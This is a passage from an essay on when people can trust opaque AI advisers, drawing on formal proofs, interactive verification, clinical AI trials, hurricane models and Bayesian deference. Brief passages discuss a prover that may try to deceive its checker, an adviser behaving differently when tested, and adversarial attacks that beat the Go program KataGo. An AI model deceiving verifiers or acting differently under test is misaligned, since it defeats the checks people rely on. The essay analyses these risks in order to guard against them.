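Mathematicians had a similar dispute over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all possible maps to a list of more than a thousand configurations and having a computer check each one. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this was the first proof mathematicians could not survey, meaning read through and check for themselves. Anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on the result of a computer experiment.

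Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a colleague called Simon, so brilliant that they began to accept "Simon says" as a justification for results they could not follow. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people had much better evidence that computers were reliable.

Georges Gonthier later verified the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant, in 2004 according to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*. This replaced trust in a program written for a single problem with trust in a general checker that many people use. It largely answered the worry about mistakes but made the proof no easier to survey. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case, because mathematicians always knew the strategy of Appel and Haken's proof and left only the individual cases to the machine. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: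 "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that an unintelligible proof lacks what mathematicians want from proofs. They write that proofs have historically contained ideas that experts could understand, discuss and use in further work. A proof also let each reader believe the result without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle she could work through it alone. Many people regard formal proofs as the ideal because they give the most certainty. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal, centred on understanding.

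De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Riemann proof has so far given nobody much understanding, but it does not follow that people should withhold belief. Anyone with a machine that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the check, relying on hardware and software rather than on Alpöge's word. By contrast, most mathematicians who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have never gone through its proof, and De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians in practice have to trust one another outside their own fields.

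A proof that people can understand can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had told him of problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. At that point, Alpöge's proof was still the best reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody could read it.

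The mathematician who accepts the proof is better off than the neurologist with her unexplained recommendation. She can check the verdict and safely combine it with what she knows, because nothing she learns later can undermine a theorem that really has been proved, whereas a patient's admission can undermine the case for a drug. Many published results begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and she can now use them without the "if". She can't yet apply the method to another open problem, because someone has to extract it from the code first. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this to take years. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that his profession should give less credit for finding proofs and more for "digesting" them, so that a result eventually gets its right proof and not just its first one.

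### When the written argument and the Lean proof differ

Publishing a readable paper alongside the Lean code gives mathematicians both certainty and understanding only if the paper and the code contain the same argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked for a Lean version, and the chatbot produced one with the correct factors, which Lean accepted. This established the theorem but gave no support to the written proof, which was still wrong.

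The main example is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* using the derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, because it sums a different infinite series. The paper and the code also reach different bounds on the effect of pressure, using substantially different arguments.

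Bastounis and colleagues do not call the written proof wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The extra derivative may well be harmless, since the weaker lemma was evidently enough for the final result. But a mathematician who used the stronger lemma in her own work would be relying on a claim that no kernel had checked. Her position would be much like that of a doctor given an unfaithful explanation, because the argument that convinced her was not the one behind the certified result.

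Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of written mathematics in general, and that the problem is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, so a careful translator may still get a particular paper right. But it means someone has to check the translation separately, because a successful run of Lean doesn't establish that the translation is faithful.

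### Freivalds's test

Lean needs the complete proof, but in an *interactive proof*, a verifier uses random questions to test a claim made by a much more powerful prover. The verifier examines only a small part of what it would need to establish the claim directly, but accepts a small, known risk of error. A test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows why random questions are so effective, although its prover has to answer only once.

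Suppose an adviser multiplies two square tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, and reports the result as *C*. If each has 1,000 rows and columns, repeating the calculation by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead tosses a coin for each column to make a random list *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. This takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is correct, the two answers always agree.

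Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the adviser reports a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. If the coin tosses give *r* = (0, 1), the verifier finds that *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) but *Cr* is (22, 51), so she catches the error. If they give *r* = (1, 0), she gets (19, 43) both times, and the false product passes. The wrong entry is in the second column, so the check catches it whenever the second toss gives a 1, which happens half the time.

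The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has some nonzero entry *d*. In that row, the entry of *Dr* equals *d* times one coin toss plus a remainder that depends on the other tosses. For any given remainder, the two possible values of this toss give results that differ by *d*, so at most one of them can be zero. A false product therefore passes each check with probability at most 1/2, and all of ten independent checks with probability at most 1/1,024.

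The verifier learns nothing about how the adviser multiplied the matrices, and she needs no record of its past reliability. The bound holds even if the adviser is trying to deceive her, as long as it must commit to *C* before it can know *r*. However, the bound of 1/1,024 is on the chance that a false product passes all ten checks, not the chance that a product that passes is false. If half of the adviser's products are wrong, one that passes is false at most about once in a thousand times. If 99 percent are wrong, one that passes could still be false about 9 percent of the time, and she should do more checks. Ten more lower that to about one in 10,000.

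### Checkers who make mistakes

Freivalds's bound assumes that the verifier gets her arithmetic right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens when a human verifier sometimes gets it wrong. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, which is 1/2 for Freivalds's test. Let *c* be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that she bungles, so its overall chance of passing is at most

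*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

She keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* each time the claim passes a check. If the claim fails a check, she rejects it. She accepts it once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. If *δ* is 5 percent, the score has to reach 20. If she runs out of time first, she doesn't accept the claim.

Zhang and colleagues prove that she will then accept a false claim with probability at most *δ*, whatever the AI answers. When the claim is false, her score grows by a factor of 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it does not grow. The same is true of a gambler's money in a game where the odds are never in his favour. If he starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt, he has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

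Under their second theorem, if the AI gives an adequate answer with a probability of at least *a* in each round, and *K* passed checks in a row are enough to reach the threshold, the verifier accepts a true claim with a probability of at least (*ac*)*ᴷ*. Each additional check protects her against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail. Suppose she does ten of Freivalds's checks and gets each right 90 percent of the time. She accepts a false product with a probability of at most 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 395. But even if the AI always answers adequately, the theorem guarantees only about a 35 percent chance that she accepts a true product.

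A more careful person can do better with several small checks than with one large one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone who multiplies two matrices directly has about a 94 percent chance of making no mistake, so the risk of accepting a false product could be up to 6.2 percent. If she spends the same total effort on five of Freivalds's checks, the risk is at most 3.3 percent, and she still accepts a true product at least 91 percent of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how mental load causes mistakes, which nobody has measured for this task. Direct multiplication also meets the researchers' targets when they halve its assumed load.

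Small checks are of little use if they rarely expose an error. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who tests an AI-written schedule by checking one of its 100 requirements at random. If only one requirement is unmet, each check has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. If she judges each requirement with 90 percent accuracy, she needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of missing the error down to 5 percent. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if her mistakes are independent, would reduce that risk to 1 percent. Freivalds's test is powerful because one wrong entry affects the result for at least half of all possible coin tosses, whereas a mistake in a schedule, or in a long argument in English, usually affects only the place where it occurs.

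The theorems also require a value for *c* that holds whatever the AI does, even if it gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse. Zhang and colleagues have no such value for people, and no humans took part in their simulations. One language model defended an answer while another questioned it, but unlike in a debate, no model argued the other side.

A small Claude model questioned a larger one about its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. Of the answers the small model accepted without revision, 93.5 percent were right, compared with 51.1 percent of the rest. On a harder set of exam questions, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong initial answers and only 25 percent of the right ones. A stronger pair of models distinguished right from wrong answers better on that set, and its verifier accepted 37 percent of the wrong answers and 73 percent of the right ones. The verifying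 models followed neither the prescribed checks nor the scoring rule, so the simulations do not test the theorems. They suggest that questioning a more capable system is an unreliable substitute for an exact check.

### Advice with no exact statement to certify

An exact check needs an exact statement of what is being checked, and even in software, people have to supply that statement. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove that the code behind the messaging service Signal has certain security properties. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that define what the code is supposed to do and how the processor executes it. Lean can check the proof, but if those definitions leave out a kind of attack, the proof gives no protection against it.

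An exact statement can't always be checked either. In Go, it is either true or false that a player who makes move 37 can win against every possible reply. But a direct proof would have to cover too many continuations to write down, and no one has found a shorter proof.

The neurologist has advice, "Switch this man to the second drug," rather than a statement of this kind. The advice depends partly on how the patient weighs fewer seizures against side effects. She could turn it into a prediction, for instance that his seizures will fall by half within three months, but no one could prove this from his medical record. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees likewise exclude contested judgments and tasks whose evidence is unavailable.

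A program could still certify parts of the advice, such as the dose calculation or the claim that the second drug is not on a list of those that interact badly with the patient's other medicines. These checks take little effort, and hospitals should want them. But the program relies on the patient's record, so it would not detect that the laboratory had mixed up his blood sample with someone else's. It also would not show whether the second drug is likely to help him more than the first. To judge that, the neurologist needs to know how often the adviser has been right about similar patients.

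## Measuring how often the adviser is right

Since nobody can certify "switch this man to the second drug", the neurologist has to rely on the adviser's record. To measure it, someone compares the adviser's verdicts on past cases with what turned out to be true and counts how many were right. The hard parts are choosing cases that resemble the ones she will face and knowing what the right verdicts would have been.

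### Accuracy and calibration

Much of the best evidence comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors have read these tracings for about a century, but neural networks trained on large collections of them now find conditions that doctors mostly miss. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparisons between such programs and hospital physicians. In one, the physicians caught on average 23.5 percent of the patients with hyperkalaemia, a dangerous excess of potassium in the blood, while the program caught 67.5 percent. This share is the test's *sensitivity*. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, was about 98 percent for both.

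A doctor who receives an alert needs to know instead how likely the alert is to be right, which depends on how common the condition is. About 97 percent of this program's alerts are right if half of the patients tested have hyperkalaemia, but only about 39 percent are if 2 percent have it. Lin and colleagues warn that the contests used test sets with unusually many sick patients, so the results may not hold in ordinary practice.

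An adviser that gives probabilities is *calibrated* if the events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities. The calibration of human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center is checked every year. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 664 occasions in 2025 when the forecasters gave the chance that a patch of disturbed Atlantic weather would become a tropical cyclone. The two-day forecasts were well calibrated on the whole, but cyclones formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated chance was between 70 and 90 percent.

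Calibration is not enough. If 7 percent of a hospital's patients develop an infection, a program that estimates every patient's risk at 7 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctors decide whom to treat. Calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the neurologist's adviser is 90 percent confident in each of its recommendations for 200 patients and is right about 180 of them. It may have been right about 99 of the 100 who took their tablets and only 81 of the 100 who skipped them.

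Statisticians call the group from which someone takes such a figure the *reference class*. The man with seizures belongs to many such classes, including patients with epilepsy, men of his age and people who skip their tablets. People in a narrower class resemble him more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the figure is less certain. Without the adviser's reasons, the neurologist has to guess which class to use, or test many and risk finding differences that are due to chance.

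### Accurate predictions that would have been bad advice

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the team decided against using them on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another model trained on the same data had produced rules that people could read. One of those rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

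The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that sent them home because of the low score would have removed the care that kept them alive. The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. It showed the same effect for asthma and a similar one for chest pain.

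Doctors found the fault because they could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. More testing on old records would not have exposed it, because the asthma patients in those records did survive. A hospital whose adviser has no readable counterpart needs to find out what happens when staff act on the advice. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients' doctors receive the advice.

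### Trials of unexplained alerts

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a trial in Taiwan of 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. A program read each patient's ECG and estimated the risk of death. If a patient in the intervention group scored higher than 95 percent of a general patient population, the physician received a report and a warning that the patient was at high risk. About a tenth of emergency and ward patients score that high. The warning came with no reason that a physician could have found in the ECG.

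Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the control group, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. The reduction came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. Lin and colleagues write that they have not yet established exactly how the alerts lowered mortality. In the control group, patients with high scores were more likely to die of cancer and sepsis as well as heart disease, so the program seems to detect how ill a patient is in general.

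The result is good evidence that the alerts helped, although the true effect could be small. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 1 percent to a 30 percent reduction in the death rate. Several of the researchers may also profit from sales of the program outside Taiwan's military hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, includes no other randomised trial that reports lower mortality as its main result. Doctors have long prescribed drugs on evidence like this without knowing how the drugs work, and the philosopher Alex John London uses this precedent to defend opaque AI.

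Other trials have used ECGs to look for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. People often have no symptoms at first, and experts cannot see the subtle signs in the ECG, but an ultrasound scan of the heart can confirm or rule out the condition. In a Mayo Clinic trial with 22,641 patients, staff received an email suggesting that they consider a scan. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, the accompanying report briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions. Staff got a reminder if they neither ordered a scan nor explained why not.

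*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, an October 2026 meta-analysis, combines this trial with one in Taiwan and one in Nigeria, covering 37,467 people. Staff who received AI results made 36 percent more new diagnoses of low ejection fraction. The Nigerian trial screened women during and after pregnancy. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that its detection rate was 4.1 percent in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group.

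More diagnoses may not lead to better outcomes for patients. In the Taiwanese trial of hospital inpatients, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), about 17 percent of patients in each group had a scan. After 30 days, 4.3 percent of the intervention group and 4.5 percent of the control group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treatment for a weak heart may take longer than a month to show benefits, so the trial does not settle whether the alerts save lives.

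In December 2025, a team led by Douglas Simonetto at the Mayo Clinic published a trial of a program that looks for signs of liver disease in ECGs. The researchers assigned whole primary care teams to receive the program's alerts or not (Boateng and Duong, 2026, *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis*). The trial included 98 teams with 15,596 patients (Verma, 2026, *AI-Enhanced ECGs Doubles Detection of Advanced chronic Liver Disease*). Each alert flagged a patient as probably having advanced liver disease and recommended a particular blood test, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

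The alerts roughly doubled the detection of advanced disease. Among patients whose ECGs the program had marked as positive, staff with alerts found some liver scarring in 8.4 percent and staff without them in 1.1 percent, according to EMJ's *AI ECG Screening Improves Liver Cirrhosis Detection*. Staff did not always follow the alerts, so these figures measure the program and its users together. The Mayo Clinic explains that a scarred liver can raise pressures that affect the heart. This makes it credible that such a program could work, but a doctor can't learn from it what in a particular patient's tracing set off the alert.

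Doctors check an alert about the liver or a weak heart with a blood test or a scan before anyone starts treatment. A false alarm therefore leads only to an unnecessary test, and doctors can reasonably act on alerts that are usually wrong. The neurologist has no test that would tell her in advance which drug will work, so she needs either a more reliable adviser than those doctors do or a trial in which doctors followed the AI's advice about drugs.

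### Testing at a new hospital

A good result at one hospital is limited evidence that a system will work at another, where patients, equipment and record-keeping may differ. The best-known cautionary example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, developed the model, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

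Epic had reported a chance of between 0.76 and 0.83 that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. On this common measure, a coin toss would achieve 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured 0.63. At the alert level the hospital had chosen, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis although it flagged 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 7 percent, involved a patient whom the model flagged and doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

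Researchers independent of the company discovered this without needing to understand the model, by comparing its scores with what happened to their own hospital's patients. A hospital considering an adviser can do the same before relying on it, by running the system for some months without showing staff the results. Such a silent test would have revealed the sepsis model's poor performance, but not the asthma problem, because the asthma patients would still have gone to intensive care. The hospital would also need a trial to detect that problem.

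### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters can measure accuracy more easily because a forecast does not change a hurricane's course. Within five days they know where the hurricane went and how strong it was, and they can score every forecast of it. Because of this, they came to trust an opaque AI model unusually fast.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model uses patterns in past weather to predict what will follow from the current state of the atmosphere, without solving the physics equations that conventional models use. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, told Michigan Public (2025) that these patterns are too subtle for a person to find unaided. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy is uncomfortable about not knowing why the model gets the right answer, but still calls its performance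 impressive.

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the model's average errors in 2025 with those of the official forecasts for the same storms and times. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind speed errors are in knots.

| What was forecast | Days ahead | Official error | DeepMind error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, Atlantic | 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| Track, Atlantic | 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Track, eastern Pacific | 3 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
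| Track, eastern Pacific | 5 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Wind speed, Atlantic | 3 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Wind speed, Atlantic | 5 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Wind speed, eastern Pacific | 3 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Wind speed, eastern Pacific | 5 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

Whether the model beat the official forecast depended on the quantity being forecast, the ocean and the number of days ahead. The official forecasters had begun using AI models that year, so the comparison is not between AI and unaided people.

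A European AI model shows even more clearly why the reference class matters. In 2025 it predicted hurricane tracks better than the official forecasts, but its predictions of strength were no better than a simple baseline that ignores the current weather. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes this largely to coarse training data in which hurricanes weaken too quickly. DeepMind avoided the problem by also training its model on the recorded strengths of past hurricanes. Routine scoring had revealed the European model's fault by the end of the season, and in August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

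The lead of DeepMind's model in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors in the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30 percent lower than those of the official forecasts, and its strength forecasts were about as accurate, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, it predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted a track towards Louisiana. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that three days ahead it forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours. The official forecast of the storm's strength was better. Developers now update AI models within months or even weeks, so last year's record may partly reflect an earlier version of the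 model.

Forecasters at the hurricane centre still blend the best models instead of issuing DeepMind's forecast alone. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that they do this because each storm is difficult to forecast in its own way. Forecasters also provide continuity, since a single model's prediction can change drastically between updates. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predicted track jumped about while the official one moved steadily east. People deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth, and average errors don't measure how steady a forecast is.

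### How many clean cases are enough

Averages also reveal little about rare disasters. Suppose an adviser has made no serious mistake in *n* independent cases. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *f*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

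After 300 cases without a failure, the neurologist can say with 95 percent confidence that the adviser fails less than 1 percent of the time. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If she sees ten suitable patients a week, the first target takes her about seven months and the second nearly 58 years. A single failure in *n* cases raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so she would need about 470 cases to support "under 1 percent".

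In Jackson's example, where the wrong drug kills, the doctor should follow the adviser only if it is right more than about 99.9 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident of that, she needs roughly 3,000 cases without an error. For many decisions with such high stakes, no single hospital will have enough similar patients, so hospitals will have to pool their records, though the pooled cases will be less like each hospital's own.

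The cases also have to be independent. The hurricane centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they concerned only 13 storms, and a model that misjudges the winds steering a storm will probably get several forecasts for that storm wrong in a row. If a model made no gross errors in 240 independent forecasts, the upper bound on its rate of such errors would be about 1 percent. If each storm counted as only one case, the bound would be about 20 percent. The 2026 season added few Atlantic cases. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there, and only Isaias became a hurricane.

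One storm can matter more to the people in its path than the rest of the season, so a model's average error can be of little use to them. In 2025 the main American physics-based model wrongly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica. Local 10 reports that this storm alone raised the model's average Atlantic track error by 20 to 30 percent for forecasts four to seven days ahead.

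The 3/*n* rule also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones and that the adviser does not behave differently when someone is testing it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The Go program KataGo has an enormous record of strong play, but Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to find its weaknesses and beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to connect its stones in a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring. The attack can work even when KataGo takes 10 million search steps before each move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

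KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers then retrained the attacker, which won 65 percent of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers added positions from this attack as well, and the researchers trained another attacker. It won 56 percent of its games against a May 2024 version, even though KataGo now had 16 times as many search steps for each move. Both new attackers won less often than the original had against the undefended program, so the extra training reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

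KataGo can play well on average and still have this weakness because ordinary opponents hardly ever create the dangerous ring. Suppose the ring appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary games and KataGo always loses when it does. There is about a 74 percent chance that it never appears in 30,000 test games. If it didn't appear, the testers would conclude that this kind of failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 games, and they would be right about ordinary games. But an opponent who knew how to build the ring could create it on purpose and win most of the time.

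A drug company might try to defeat the neurologist's adviser, even though her patients are not trying to, by searching for entries in a patient's record that make it recommend the company's drug. Unusual cases can also become common by accident, for example when a laboratory changes its equipment. The hospital can search for such weaknesses before it uses the adviser, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, and may find in a week weaknesses that years of ordinary cases would not reveal. The hospital learns less if the search finds nothing, because a new attack succeeded against KataGo even after its developers had trained it against the known ones. People could easily play the positions that defeated KataGo correctly, so even an adviser with a far better record than the advisee can miss a danger that she would see.

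## Weighing a verdict against one's own judgment

Suppose the neurologist can keep the man on the first drug (A) or switch him to the second (B), and one of the two is better for him. She is 80 percent sure that it is A. Her adviser recommends B, and she has good evidence that the adviser picks the better drug 95 percent of the time.

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is easiest to use with odds. The odds for B are the probability that B is better divided by the probability that A is. The neurologist multiplies the odds she had before the advice by a ratio that measures its strength: how often the adviser recommends B when B is better, divided by how often it recommends B when A is better. If the adviser's errors are independent of her evidence, the new odds are

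(0.2/0.8) × (0.95/0.05) = 4.75,

which is a probability of 4.75/5.75, or about 0.83.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 patients for whom she is 80 percent sure that A is better, A is better for 800, and the adviser wrongly recommends B for 40 of these. B is better for the other 200, and the adviser recommends it for 190 of them. So the adviser recommends B for 230 patients and is right about 190 of them.

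If *h* is her confidence in A and *r* is the adviser's reliability, the odds for B are

((1 − *h*)/*h*) × (*r*/(1 − *r*)).

They exceed 1 exactly when *r*/(1 − *r*) is greater than *h*/(1 − *h*), which means *r* is greater than *h*. So if the two mistakes are equally bad, she should follow the adviser when its reliability exceeds her confidence in the other option. The comparison uses her confidence about this patient, so a doctor with a worse average record than the adviser can still be right to overrule it in a case she finds clear. But if she is right only 80 percent of the times she feels 99 percent sure, she should use 80 percent for *h*.

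Often one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the second drug has a dangerous side effect, and switching the man wrongly would do nine times as much harm as switching him rightly would do good. She should then switch only if the odds for B are above 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Since she starts from odds of 0.2/0.8, *r*/(1 − *r*) must be above 36, which means the adviser's reliability must be above 36/37, or about 0.973. An adviser that is right 95 percent of the time should convince her that B is probably better, but she should still keep him on A. The calculation was easier for Jackson's doctor because she could not tell B from C. Her own odds were even, so the probability that the adviser was right was simply its reliability.

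### Evidence counted twice

The calculation assumes that the adviser is equally reliable whichever drug is better. Suppose instead that it recommends B for only 60 percent of the patients who need B, but for 1 percent of those who need A. Among the neurologist's 1,000 patients, it would be right about 91 percent of the time, which is worse than before. Yet when it recommends B, the odds that B is the better drug are (0.2/0.8) × (0.60/0.01) = 15, a probability of about 0.94. She needs to know how often the adviser gives this particular verdict by mistake, which she can't work out from its overall accuracy.

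An AI system's agreement with a person's own judgment is stronger evidence when their errors are independent, but independence is hard to secure. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if they look at the same X-ray and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 6.5 percent.

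People tend to treat such agreement as independent confirmation, and Amin and colleagues show that this can make good information harmful. In a simple case of their model, a doctor estimates a quantity from ten equally accurate measurements. An adviser reports the average of four measurements, three of which she already has. If she added only the new measurement, her expected squared error would fall by about 9 percent. If she treats the adviser's figure as four new measurements, she counts three of them twice, and her expected squared error rises by about 2 percent. According to Amin and colleagues, when the overlap is large, a person who makes this mistake should never combine her judgment with the AI's, but should use only her own while the AI is weak and only the AI's once it is strong.

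### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have also studied complete deference, where the advisee simply takes over the adviser's probability. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, states the principle in terms adapted from Haim Gaifman. If *P* stands for the advisee's probabilities and *P*′ for the adviser's, she treats the adviser as an *expert* if, for every claim *H* in its field,

*P*(*H* | the adviser has *P*′) = *P*′(*H*).

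The vertical bar means "given that". Elga treats his weather forecaster this way, so given that her probability of rain is 60 percent, his is 60 percent too.

The principle assumes that the adviser has all the advisee's relevant information and draws the right conclusions from it. The first assumption fails if Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster doesn't know this and puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. He should not adopt her figure, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. If *X* is his extra information, the rule becomes

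*P*(*H* | the adviser has *P*′) = *P*′(*H* | *X*).

Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a *guru*. But an ordinary forecast does not include *P*′(*H* | *X*). *Local and Global Deference* distinguishes principles that require deference given the expert's view of a single claim from those that require it given the expert's views of every claim. A bare verdict reveals at most the adviser's view of one claim, and the advisee may need the adviser's views of other claims too.

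Suppose the neurologist would think the two drugs equally promising if the patient had not admitted to skipping his tablets, and the admission alone makes her 80 percent sure of A. The adviser gives B a 95 percent chance. If it didn't know about the skipped tablets, her probability for B should be 83 percent, as before. If it took them into account, her evidence is already part of its figure, and she should be 95 percent sure of B. The adviser recommends B in both cases, but if a wrong switch does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, she should switch only in the second.

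### Surprising moves

If Elga's trusted weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy and not follow her. But a Go player would have been wrong to dismiss AlphaGo's move 37 just because it was strange.

Bayes's rule explains the difference. Suppose a strong amateur gives a strange move a 5 percent chance of being the best one, and then a player who finds the best move 95 percent of the time chooses it. If there were only two possible moves, the odds that the move is best would be (0.05/0.95) × (0.95/0.05) = 1, so the amateur should now think it as likely as not to be best. But Go offers many moves, and if the player's mistakes are spread evenly over 100 of them, he will make this particular mistake only once in 2,000 positions. The odds then rise to 100 to 1 in its favor. Rain of eggplants is so improbable to begin with that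 no forecaster with a realistic record could make it likely by predicting it.

The amateur should be more cautious if something could produce exactly this mistake, such as KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones or a person putting the stone in the wrong place.

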